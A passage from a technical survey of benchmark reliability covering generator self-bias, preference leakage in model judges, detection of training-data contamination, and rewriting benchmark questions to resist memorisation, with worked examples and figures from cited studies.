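A model that checks a related model's work can misread a problem in the same way and miss the error. In *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 wrote the solutions and test inputs for the programming problems, and running the solutions produced the expected outputs. DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed whether the tests matched the problems. Another step could work against DeepSeek's models, because the researchers discarded every problem that a smaller DeepSeek model solved in all ten attempts. It is hard to guess which effect is larger.

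A simple safeguard for database tasks would be to have a model from another developer write its own query from only the instruction and the table. If the two queries return different results, a person should inspect the task. The answer check in Silencer is similar, but it leaves the final decision to the generator. The safeguard would still miss an error that both models make.

A verifier can also favour the generator's way of working even when the reference is correct. In *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026), a model first completes a task with tools on real servers. Another step turns the recording of that run into checkpoints, such as a tool the agent must call or a value that must appear. During the test, agents receive the recorded responses instead of live ones. A call that resembles nothing in the recording returns an error, so an agent that takes a completely different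 route fails. Only 15.5% of the tool checkpoints accept more than one tool. An agent that tends to choose the same tools as the recorded model therefore has an advantage, even if other routes are just as good.

### Evidence from agent and coding tasks

Kamiński and colleagues spread the writing of their 750 tasks across several model families (models from the same developer that share a name and much of their training). A program scored the results, and a task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts. For the 17 models whose families had written some of the tasks, the average advantage on those tasks was 0.5 percentage points. Single models varied a lot:

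| Model | Own family's tasks | Other tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |

Some of these groups are small. Judging by the percentages, Claude models wrote about 30 of the tasks and MiniMax models about 25, compared with about 114 for GLM. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain GLM-5.1's lead on its family's tasks, but GLM models might have written easier tasks, which every agent would do better on. Unlike the formula for relative performance, this comparison does not adjust for difficulty. The researchers published the result of every run, so anyone could check how the other agents did on GLM's tasks.

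When Kamiński and colleagues removed the tasks written by each model's own family, GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third, and the rest of the ranking hardly changed. Removing these tasks is an easy precaution for any benchmark with several generators.

*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) shows that differences in question difficulty can look like an advantage for models from the question writer's family. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT correctly answered 53.6% of the questions written by Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and 47.9% of those written by Qwen and DeepSeek models, a gap of 5.7 points. The average model also did 2.7 points better on Gemini's questions, which leaves a possible family advantage of 3 points. After a regression that adjusted for the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model, no family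 had a significant advantage.

*DevBench* (2026) reached a similar result for code. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidate tasks, and in a regression, belonging to the generator's family had only a small, statistically insignificant effect.

A smaller experiment in *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) seems to point the other way. GPT-5 completed 30.2% of agent tasks written by GPT-5-mini and 51.9% of those by GPT-4.1, but only 26.4% of those by Claude Sonnet 4. With 53 tasks per generator, the gap between GPT-5-mini's tasks and Claude's is only two tasks. The difference was much clearer in GPT-5's score for finding the relevant information, which was 0.95 and 0.88 on the GPT-written tasks but 0.56 on Claude's. GPT-5 was the only model tested in this comparison, so its lower scores may simply mean that Claude wrote harder tasks.

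The same problem affects tests of knowledge and reasoning. *BenchBench* (2026) found that most model families did slightly better on their own questions, while Claude and Qwen3 did worse. It warns that a family that writes harder questions can appear biased against itself. A generator's family can also do well because benchmark makers tend to choose strong models as generators. In *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the generators' families scored 5.9 points higher overall but had no additional advantage on model-written tasks.

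The cleanest design changes only the generator. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for model judges, replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the generator and kept the source documents, prompts and checks the same. The two rankings of 21 judges had a correlation of 0.917, which rose to 0.979 when the two generators were excluded. The choice of generator therefore mainly affected the generators' own positions. Benchmark makers who can use only one generator could leave it out of the ranking, although closely related models might still benefit.

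### Models that learned from the generator

A model distilled from a generator outside its own family can inherit that generator's habits. The clearest evidence concerns models used as judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained small student models on the answers. The large models then compared the students' responses to new questions.

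The researchers measured how much more often a student won when its own teacher was the judge. If each of two students wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, the score is 20%. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, based on Mistral-7B, the score depended on how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
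| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer of the data had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Learning from a model's outputs therefore mattered more than belonging to the same model family. The effect was not universal, since the score for students of GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that judges from the Claude and GPT families favoured models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

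Much of this bias concerns style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove stylistic features, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Bias was smallest on mathematical questions, which have definite answers. These results therefore do not carry over directly to a benchmark where a program checks the answers. A student could still benefit there if it had learned its teacher's mistakes or the teacher's way of interpreting unclear instructions.

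LifelongAgentBench contains a possible case, because Zheng and colleagues tested two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the benchmark's generator. Without examples of earlier successes, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B completed 7% of the database tasks and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B completed 10%. Both did worse than the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The low scores show that any advantage was too small to make up for the models' other weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues blame the models' long reasoning, which fills up the input and can disrupt the environment. But a weak model can still have an advantage. A score of 7% means 35 of the 500 tasks passed. If the model passed 10 of those only because it repeated errors in R1's reference queries, its score would otherwise have been 5%. It is equally possible that there were no such cases.

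Comparing the distilled models with the two Instruct models does not settle the question, because they differ in more than their exposure to R1. Researchers could have a different model write 500 database tasks that require the same skills, then check whether the distilled models do relatively better on R1's set. If that advantage disappeared after people corrected the reference queries in both sets, wrong references would be the likely cause. The experiment would work better with R1 itself, which Zheng and colleagues did not test, or with a stronger model trained on its outputs, because differences are hard to measure when a model fails nine tasks in ten.

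## Measuring overlap with training data and its effect on scores

A suspiciously high score can come from self-bias or practice as well as from leakage. To establish leakage, researchers have to find the test in the training data or, if the data is secret, look for traces of the test in the model's behaviour. Measuring how much a leak raised the score is harder still, because the leaked tasks may also be easier than the rest.

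### Searching open training data

For LessLeak-Bench, Zhou and colleagues compared about 109,000 benchmark samples with 46 million files of StarCoder's training data. Matching samples only with files in the same programming language still gives 1.7 trillion pairs. People cannot read that many, so a program first picked out the pairs with similar text.

The program cuts each text into n-grams, which are runs of $n$ neighbouring tokens (words, numbers or symbols). Zhou and colleagues used $n = 2$. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of n-grams in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

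$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The SQL statement about experiment 105 has 12 different pairs of neighbouring tokens, if each word, number and equals sign counts as a token. Its similarity to other texts would be:

| Text in the training data | Shared pairs | Pairs in either text | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same statement | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| The same, but for experiment 106 | 11 | 13 | 0.85 |
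| The same, but for experiment 106 and 20 hours | 9 | 15 | 0.60 |
| `UPDATE lab_runs SET status = "finished", hours = 20 WHERE run_id = 31;` | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| The same statement in a file with 200 different pairs | 12 | 200 | 0.06 |

Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7, so only the first two rows would count as possible duplicates. Changing two numbers is enough to put a statement this short below the threshold, although it would hardly matter in a long program. The last row is more worrying, because the search compares whole files and a file on GitHub may contain dozens of solutions. Some other filters instead measure containment, the share of the test's n-grams that occur in the file, which is 100% in the last row.

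Calculating the similarity of 1.7 trillion pairs directly would take too long, so MinHash reduces each text to a short signature. A hash function assigns a practically random number to every n-gram, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every n-gram in the two texts has the same chance of getting the smallest number overall. The two texts have the same minimum only if that n-gram occurs in both, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard similarity $J$. With 100 hash functions, each text has a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of matching numbers estimates $J$.

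Locality-sensitive hashing then saves the program from comparing every pair of signatures. It divides each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and selects two texts for comparison only if they match on a whole band. The probability of this is

$$1-(1-J^r)^b$$

For example, with 20 bands of five numbers, the program would select 97% of pairs with a similarity of 0.7 but only 5% of those with a similarity of 0.3.

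Two human annotators then labelled each of the 6,691 pairs above the threshold, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 1,950 pairs as duplicates, but the share varied widely between benchmarks. All 84 pairs were duplicates for QuixBugs, compared with 221 of 2,175 for SWE-bench and none of 1,330 for a set of Java code review tasks. Without this check, the code review tasks could have looked badly contaminated.

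### How much leakage the search found

Most of the 83 benchmarks had little or no leakage, but a few had a lot:

| Benchmark | Task | Leaked samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Repairing one-line bugs | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | Recognising code with the same function | 508 of 912 | 55.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
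| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 3 of 164 | 1.8% |
| APPS | Solving programming problems | 108 of 10,000 | 1.1% |

Leakage averaged 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. These averages give every benchmark the same weight, so QuixBugs, with only 40 programs, accounts for 2.8 of the 4.8 points for Python. About 1.3% of all Python samples leaked. Zhou and colleagues give the share for APPS as 10.8%, which must be an error, since 108 of its 10,000 samples is about 1.1%. Correcting it lowers the Python average to 4.5%.

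Zhou and colleagues found 29 leaked samples in DebugBench, the set of faulty LeetCode programs that inspired LifelongAgentBench's leakage defence. One was in Python, 6 were in Java and 22 were in C++, which together make up 0.7% of the benchmark's roughly 4,250 programs. The paper reports a figure of 0.02% because it divides the single Python sample by the size of the whole benchmark.

This low figure is weak evidence about later models. StarCoder's training data ends in 2022, before DebugBench existed, so it cannot contain the benchmark. The 29 matches presumably come from older solutions to the same LeetCode exercises. The training data of a 2025 model could include DebugBench itself, along with several more years of LeetCode solutions.

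### Whether the leaked problems were easier

Zhou and colleagues tested StarCoder models on APPS to see whether leakage affects scores. With one attempt per problem, StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of the leaked test problems and 0.9% of the others, a ratio of 4.9. With three attempts, it solved 13.3% and 2.2%.

The rates for leaked problems come from very few successes. The percentages are consistent with a set of 45 leaked problems, of which the model solved six, each in one of its three attempts. If it had solved leaked problems at the same rate as the others, it would have solved about one of the 45, and the chance of solving six or more would be below 1 in 1,000. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

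A real gap in scores could still come from differences in difficulty. Many of the duplicates came from collections of LeetCode solutions, and people are more likely to publish solutions to popular, manageable exercises than to very hard ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) asserts that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, were more likely to have semantic duplicates.

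A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, without any leakage, a model solves 4.1% of easy problems and 0.1% of harder ones. If 20% of the non-leaked problems are easy, it solves 0.9% of them, as StarCoder-7B did. Its score on the leaked problems then depends on how many of those are easy:

| Easy problems among the leaked ones | Score with no benefit from leakage | Ratio to 0.9% |
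|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.1% | 2.3 |
| 100% | 4.1% | 4.6 |

Zhou and colleagues did not control for difficulty, which could explain none of the gap or nearly all of it, so the ratio of 4.9 should not be read as the effect of leakage alone. APPS sorts its problems into three difficulty levels, so a simple improvement would be to compare leaked and non-leaked problems within each level.

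### Exposing a model to half of the answers

A cleaner comparison uses the same task with and without exposure. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 tasks that no model could solve without inside information. In one type, the model must complete a Python function that lists all records with a value above a threshold. The task identifies the threshold only by a code and offers 3, 5, 7 and 9 as options. A register that the model cannot see determines which is correct. A program inserts the model's choice into the function and runs it on hidden data. Before the experiment, Singh checked that the correct option passed every hidden test and that each wrong one failed at least a quarter of them.

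Singh then fine-tuned two versions of each model. One version learned the answers to half of the tasks, and the other learned the answers to the other half, with each answer appearing 64 times in the training data. Every task thus had one version that had seen its answer and one that had not, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The table gives the accuracy of both, and the difference between them on the original and altered tasks:

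| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Difference | Difference after rewording | Difference after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Exposure raised accuracy in all four cases, by more than chance can explain. If a model remembers a share $s$ of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is $s + (1-s)/4$. The measured differences then correspond to remembering only 4% to 14% of the answers. Singh multiplied the changes from fine-tuning by a factor between 0.28 and 0.44, which probably weakened the models' recall. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on this setting and can't be used to correct scores on another benchmark.

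The effect also persisted when Singh reworded the tasks or renamed their tables, columns and data fields. This makes sense because the altered tasks keep the code that identifies the answer, and the models had learned to connect that code with a value. Renaming still roughly halved the effect in one case and reduced it by more than half in another. Rewriting a task may help more when it removes such codes.

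LeakScale measures memorisation almost in isolation, because both versions of a model trained on the same format and knowing one answer doesn't help with the next. In real benchmarks, training on some tasks can improve results on others, so the effect of memorisation isn't isolated in this way. Singh's experiment also trained only one version for each half. It covers only exposure during fine-tuning, and the effect of encountering a test once among billions of web pages could be quite different.

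### Duplicates with little shared text

The task about run 31 has the same solution pattern as the task about experiment 105, but the two have no pair of tokens in common. Spiesberger and colleagues call training on such semantic duplicates soft contamination. To find them, they used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. They embedded all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, 260 GB in total, and retrieved the closest matches for each test problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each match was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the matches that Flash had accepted.

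Checking 100 matches per problem in each part of the training data revealed at least one duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems. The single closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the problems, so the result depends on the number of matches checked.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard 76% as a lower bound, because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed about 30% of one kind of CodeForces duplicate. However, false matches raise the figure, and a problem needs only one accepted match to count. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated pairs, the chance of at least one false match in 100 pairs is 63%. In a comparison with human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, so the 76% figure relies heavily on the second check.

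Standard filters would have removed few of these duplicates. The best one caught 6.5% of the confirmed CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together caught 10.9%.

To estimate how common duplicates are, the researchers looked at the 0.1% of training texts closest to each MBPP exercise. About 40% were duplicates, or roughly 4 per exercise in every 10,000 training texts. They used this rate in the experiment where regenerated MuSR story puzzles raised accuracy on unseen puzzles by 10 to 11 points. But the rate comes from short Python exercises, and they found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows what could happen if MuSR duplicates were as common as duplicates of simple coding exercises. It also included duplicates of 125 puzzles at once, so MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the training examples, which is a lot of practice in one format.

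Training on exact copies of puzzles was not clearly more harmful than training on regenerated ones. Both raised the two Qwen models' accuracy on unseen puzzles by similar amounts. Exact copies gave Olmo 3 no gain on unseen puzzles, but the difference from regenerated puzzles was not statistically significant. Removing only exact copies from training data could therefore leave much of the advantage.

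Like the task about run 31, generated tasks are likely to pass an n-gram search because their tables, names and numbers are invented, so passing is weak evidence that such a task is new. For LifelongAgentBench, a more informative check would be to retrieve the closest matches by meaning from an open training dataset such as Olmo 3's and have people judge a sample.

### Looking for traces in the model's behaviour

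If the training data is secret, outsiders can only test how the model behaves on the benchmark. The simplest measure is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. A model should predict a text from its training data better than a similar new one.

Min-K% probability applies this idea to only the most surprising part of a text. Let $S$ be the $K$% of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. The score is their average log-probability:

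$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Given the statement about experiment 105 without the instruction, a model can easily predict `SET` and `WHERE` from SQL syntax, but it has little chance of predicting 48 and 105 unless the statement was in its training data. Min-K% uses the tokens that are hardest to predict, such as these numbers, so an unusually high score suggests memorisation.

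Zhou and colleagues tested perplexity on 1,300 samples, half of them leaked. Among the samples with the lowest perplexity under StarCoder, usually only 40% to 50% had leaked, no better than choosing at random. This was a hard test, though, because the overlap search had also picked out the non-leaked samples, which closely resembled files in the training data. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Min-K% works well on exact copies but less well on paraphrases, and no single method detects every type of contamination.

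Other methods test for details that a model is unlikely to have worked out without seeing the benchmark. In an answer-guessing test, the researcher hides part of a question, such as a wrong multiple-choice option, and asks the model to fill it in. Getting the exact wording right once could be luck, but doing so repeatedly is strong evidence that the model has seen the benchmark. Failure is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, since a model may have learned the correct answer without the wrong options.

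Order tests check whether a model predicts the questions in a benchmark file more easily in their published order than in a shuffled one. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not find it easier to predict. When researchers compare the published order with 99 random ones, such a model has only a 1% chance of predicting the published order best, which limits false alarms. However, order tests can only detect training on the questions in their published order, so they would be of little use for a benchmark that stores each task in a separate folder.

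*ConStat* (2024), the method that Yuan and colleagues applied to human-made tests in their study of self-bias, looks at scores instead of probabilities. It asks whether a model does better on the suspect benchmark than its results on a reference benchmark would predict. Suppose models that score 50% on the reference usually score 60% on the suspect benchmark. A model with 50% and 75% then has 15 points to explain. The choice of reference determines what the method can find:

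- Reworded versions of the questions reveal dependence on the exact wording.
- New questions of the same kind reveal memorisation of particular questions.
- A different benchmark of the same ability reveals gains limited to one benchmark.

A regenerated set, an obvious reference for a generated benchmark, would not reveal whether a model had trained on the kinds of tasks the generator typically produces. PARAMETR-Bench's private seeds have the same limitation. ConStat reported very high contamination in Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-34B, and high contamination in Llama-3-70B.

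### How reliable the detectors are

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detectors on 25 models, mostly with known training data. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct, counting uncertain ones as failures. Each detector had a different weakness:

| Detector | How it works | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Combines many weak signals and compares the suspect texts with similar unseen texts | Mistook differences between the two sets for signs of training |
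| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Has a small model write the comparison texts | Needed far more text than a benchmark contains |
| CoDeC | Adds another example from the same dataset and checks whether the model becomes less confident | Could not distinguish trained from untrained parts of the same dataset |

LLM Dataset Inference did best, with 28 of 32 verdicts correct on the Pythia models, where matching unseen texts were available. On OLMo 2, however, it wrongly flagged questions from the training splits of MMLU and DROP, a reading test, as part of the model's training data. These questions may differ from the test questions in style or difficulty.

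CoDeC flagged every dataset in the Pythia experiment as training data, whether or not the model had trained on it, so it was right half the time. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 12 of 32 cases with 2,000 texts per dataset, and in 23 of 32 when its text generator was trained on nearly all the available data. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot replace openness about training data. Developers can also evade many detectors.

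Detection is harder still after reinforcement learning, which is a common way to train agents because a verifier can reward successful attempts automatically. In pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to give a high probability to particular texts, which is what perplexity and Min-K% measure. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own solutions and gets a reward for any that work, so it can practise a test task many times without ever seeing the reference solution.

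Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two 7B models on half of the problems in several mathematics and logic tests (*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*). They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a contaminated problem a higher score than a clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Min-K% scored 0.49 for one model and 0.42 for the other, and the best existing method scored 0.59 and 0.54.

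The Self-Critique method prompts a model to solve a problem and then to give a different solution. It measures the model's uncertainty at every token of both solutions. If the two patterns of uncertainty are very similar, the model is probably stuck on a path that earned rewards in training. Self-Critique reached an average AUC of 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for the other.

This is an improvement, but the method still often ranks a clean problem above a contaminated one. Some of the tests were also small. The two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, each had 15 contaminated and 15 clean problems, so an AUC of 0.72 has a margin of error of about 0.18. Tao and colleagues did not test agent tasks, where asking for a different solution is more complicated because the model's actions also change the environment.

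### What a negative result means

A detector may find nothing because the benchmark is clean or because the test is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of leaked tasks that a detector would find 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tasks, and $e$ is the difference between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen tasks, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.64 corresponds to an $e$ of about 0.5. Such a detector would have an 80% chance of finding a leak in the 500 database tasks in LifelongAgentBench if about 22% of them, or 111, had leaked. For a skill with only 20 tasks, the formula gives a share above 100%, so the chance of finding the leak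 would be below 80% even if the model had seen every task.

These are rough guides. When Shihab and colleagues used the formula to plan small tests, the sample sizes missed their target in all nine cases. They also found that exact copies left a stronger trace than paraphrases, which suggests that soft contamination is especially hard to detect from a model's behaviour.

The formula also requires comparable tasks that the model has definitely not seen. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that detectors based on probabilities perform near chance when seen and unseen texts are properly matched, so apparent successes may come from poor matching. It recommends that benchmark makers hold back a random share of tasks at release. The widely used benchmarks ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no held-back set.

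A task generator makes it easy to compare scores on public and private tasks. Benchmark makers could produce 1,000 valid tasks, publish a random 500 and compare later models' scores on the two halves, as PARAMETR-Bench does with its public and private seeds. Because the split is random, the two halves should be about equally hard. Zheng and colleagues could not use the tasks they left out of LifelongAgentBench as the private half, because they chose the final 500 for balance and discarded faulty tasks.

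## Rewriting an existing benchmark

Comparing scores on public and private tasks works only if a benchmark's makers held some tasks back, and the makers of many established benchmarks did not. Writing a replacement can be expensive. GPQA, a set of 448 science questions written by experts, cost over $120,000 (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*). Researchers have therefore looked for ways to update old questions automatically, so that a model gains nothing from having memorised the originals.

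### Rewording a question or writing a new one

A meaning-preserving update changes how a question looks but keeps its answer. It may replace words with synonyms, add spelling mistakes, translate the question, put a short scene before it or shuffle the answer options. Some methods combine several changes. MPA, for example, adds a scene, changes the sentence structure, uses synonyms, rewords the answer options, adds wrong ones and shuffles the full set.

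A meaning-altering update has a language model write a new question from the old one, along with a new answer. The examples below all come from one school science question:

| Update | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| None | Which statement best describes the Sun's effect on the oceans? |
| Synonyms | The same question, with "outlines" for "describes" and "impact" for "effect" |
| Mimicking | What role does the Moon play in the tides? |
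| Recall ("remember-understand") | How does the Sun drive the circulation of the oceans? |
| Application | How would you model the effect of sunlight on ocean currents? |
| Analysis | How do currents and temperature differences together affect the climate? |

Rewording the request about experiment 105 would not change the correct SQL statement, so a model that had memorised the statement could still use it. A new task would require a new statement, which someone would have to check.

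### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Sun and colleagues judge an update by two measures. Let $R(M, D)$ be the list of results of model $M$ on benchmark $D$, with 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. $D^S$ is the benchmark after update $S$, and $M^D$ is the model after training on the original benchmark. $H$ is the share of questions on which two lists differ. Then

$$\text{Fidelity}(S) = 1 - H\bigl(R(M, D),\, R(M, D^S)\bigr)$$

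$$\text{Resistance}(S) = 1 - H\bigl(R(M, D^S),\, R(M^D, D^S)\bigr)$$

Fidelity is high if an uncontaminated ("clean") model gets the same questions right before and after the update. Contamination resistance is high if training on the original questions does not change a model's results on the updated ones. With five questions, the results could look like this:

| Model and benchmark | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
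|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Clean model, update | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Contaminated model, update | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The first two rows differ on questions 3 and 4, so fidelity is 0.6. The last two differ only on question 5, so resistance is 0.8.

The clean model's accuracy is 60% on both versions, so comparing averages would not reveal that two of the five results changed. Some earlier studies compared the clean model's accuracy on the original with the contaminated model's accuracy on the update, and counted a match as success. If the contaminated model in this example had also failed question 2, its accuracy would have matched at 60%, even though the two models' results would agree only on question 1.

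Other studies reported only how far a contaminated model's score fell after the update, which doesn't show whether the test also became harder. If that score fell from 80% to 30% but a clean model scored 60% on the original, the update probably also made the test harder.

Each measure is easy to satisfy alone. Leaving a benchmark unchanged gives a fidelity of 1, and replacing a mathematics test with history questions would probably give high resistance. For tasks with partial credit, Sun and colleagues suggest using the correlation between the two lists of scores. The correlation would not detect an update that lowers every score by the same amount, because it would still be 1.

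### Twenty strategies on five benchmarks

Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to test 16 rewriting strategies that preserve a question's meaning and four that change it. They started with 14 models and kept the ten that passed three contamination detectors. The five benchmarks were ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false answers), GSM8K (school mathematics) and RepliQA (questions about invented people and places). RepliQA came out in December 2024, too late to be in any of the models' training data.

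The researchers then contaminated each model with each benchmark in two ways. To imitate an accidental leak (mild contamination), they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 other training examples and trained the model once on the mixture. To imitate deliberate cheating (intensive contamination), they trained the model three times on the benchmark alone. The effect varied widely. On RepliQA, intensive contamination raised the accuracy of Yi-1.5-34B by 92.9 percentage points but that of Falcon3-10B by only 1.9.

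These are the average results on MMLU for some of the strategies:

| Strategy | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| ITD (four changes combined) | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| MPA (six changes combined) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| Mimicking | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
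| Recall | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |
| Application | 0.658 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

On the study's 1,000 MMLU questions, mild contamination changed an average of 118 results per model without an update and 99 with MPA. MPA therefore prevented 19 changes, but it also altered 314 of the clean model's results.

No meaning-preserving strategy was significantly more resistant than the unchanged version on all five benchmarks. Rewording with ITD did give higher average resistance than no update on every benchmark, under both kinds of contamination, and the improvement was significant on some of them. But the gains were often small, such as from 0.923 to 0.937 on ARC-Challenge under mild contamination, and a comparison of ten models can easily miss an effect of that size.

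Translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance under mild contamination from 0.709 to 0.966 on RepliQA but made no difference on MMLU. One possible reason is that RepliQA requires the model to produce a memorised detail in its own words, while the translated MMLU questions kept their options in the same order, so a memorised letter was still correct. The high fidelity on RepliQA, about 0.96 for both translations, means little. Yi-1.5-34B, for example, answered at most 7.1% of the original questions correctly before contamination, so nearly all of its matching results must be failures on both versions.

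Sun and colleagues tested the meaning-altering strategies only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. All four were significantly more resistant to contamination than leaving the benchmark unchanged, with resistance between 0.91 and 0.98 under mild contamination and fidelity between 0.66 and 0.77. Recall and analysis questions were the most resistant, at 0.97 to 0.98. Sun and colleagues write that recall and application questions were the most resistant, but their results put application questions at 0.94 to 0.95.

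Mimicking, which writes new questions in a similar style, had higher fidelity and higher resistance on the two benchmarks than MPA, which heavily rewords existing questions.

Rewording a question should keep its human-written answer valid, but heavy rewording can make that answer wrong. TruthfulQA asks at what age you can vote, and the correct answer is that it depends on the country. MPA added a scene set in the United States, which made that answer incorrect. When the question is new, the generator supplies the answer. One recall question asked for the definition of "morally wrong" in contemporary ethics, and GPT-4o's answer differed from a human expert's. Philosophers disagree about the definition, so the question arguably should not have been in a multiple-choice test.

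### Other reasons for a changed result

Resistance counts every changed result as a failure of the update, including changes from right to wrong. On the original GSM8K, mild contamination changed 25% of the results but raised accuracy by only 11.5 percentage points on average, so about 18% of the results must have changed from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong. Memorisation is unlikely to have caused the changes from right to wrong. Training the same models on only the 20,000 other examples would show how many results change without any leak.

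High resistance can also mean that the updated questions are easy. Suppose a clean model answers 65% of the original questions and 98% of the new ones correctly. If it still answers that 98% correctly after contamination, resistance is at least 0.98, because only the other 2% of its results can change. Fidelity is then between 0.63 and 0.67. The recall questions had nearly these values on MMLU, so they may owe some of their resistance to being easy. Comparing the clean models' accuracy on both versions would help settle this.

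Low fidelity can come from an unstable model. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks. A language model and a second program checked that each paraphrase kept the original question's meaning, and human annotators agreed with these checks in 92% to 98% of sampled cases. The models always produced their most likely output, which largely rules out random variation between runs.

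Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points after rewording, but results on individual questions changed much more often. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 answered 52.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording and 52.7% by majority vote across the different wordings, yet the majority result differed from the original for 16.5% of the questions. The highest such rate for any model and benchmark was about 23%. Both rates also count changes between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer. A fidelity of 0.9 may therefore be about as good as rewording can achieve with some models.

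Random sampling adds more variation. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran the same clean model twice on GSM8K, and the results differed on 19% of the questions. By Sun and colleagues' formula, an update that changed nothing would have scored 0.81 for fidelity. Hou and colleagues instead use 50 attempts to estimate how often a model solves each question, and two such estimates differed by only 0.04 on average. Repeated attempts are probably even more important with agents, because small random differences can add up over many steps.

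### Suppressing memorised answers instead of changing the test

Hou and colleagues study methods that leave the benchmark alone and change how the contaminated model produces its answers. Their work is useful here mainly because it shows how badly averages can mislead. For each question $q$, they compare the probability $p_{co}(q)$ that the treated model solves it with the clean model's probability $p_{cl}(q)$:

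$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\bigl|p_{co}(q) - p_{cl}(q)\bigr|$$

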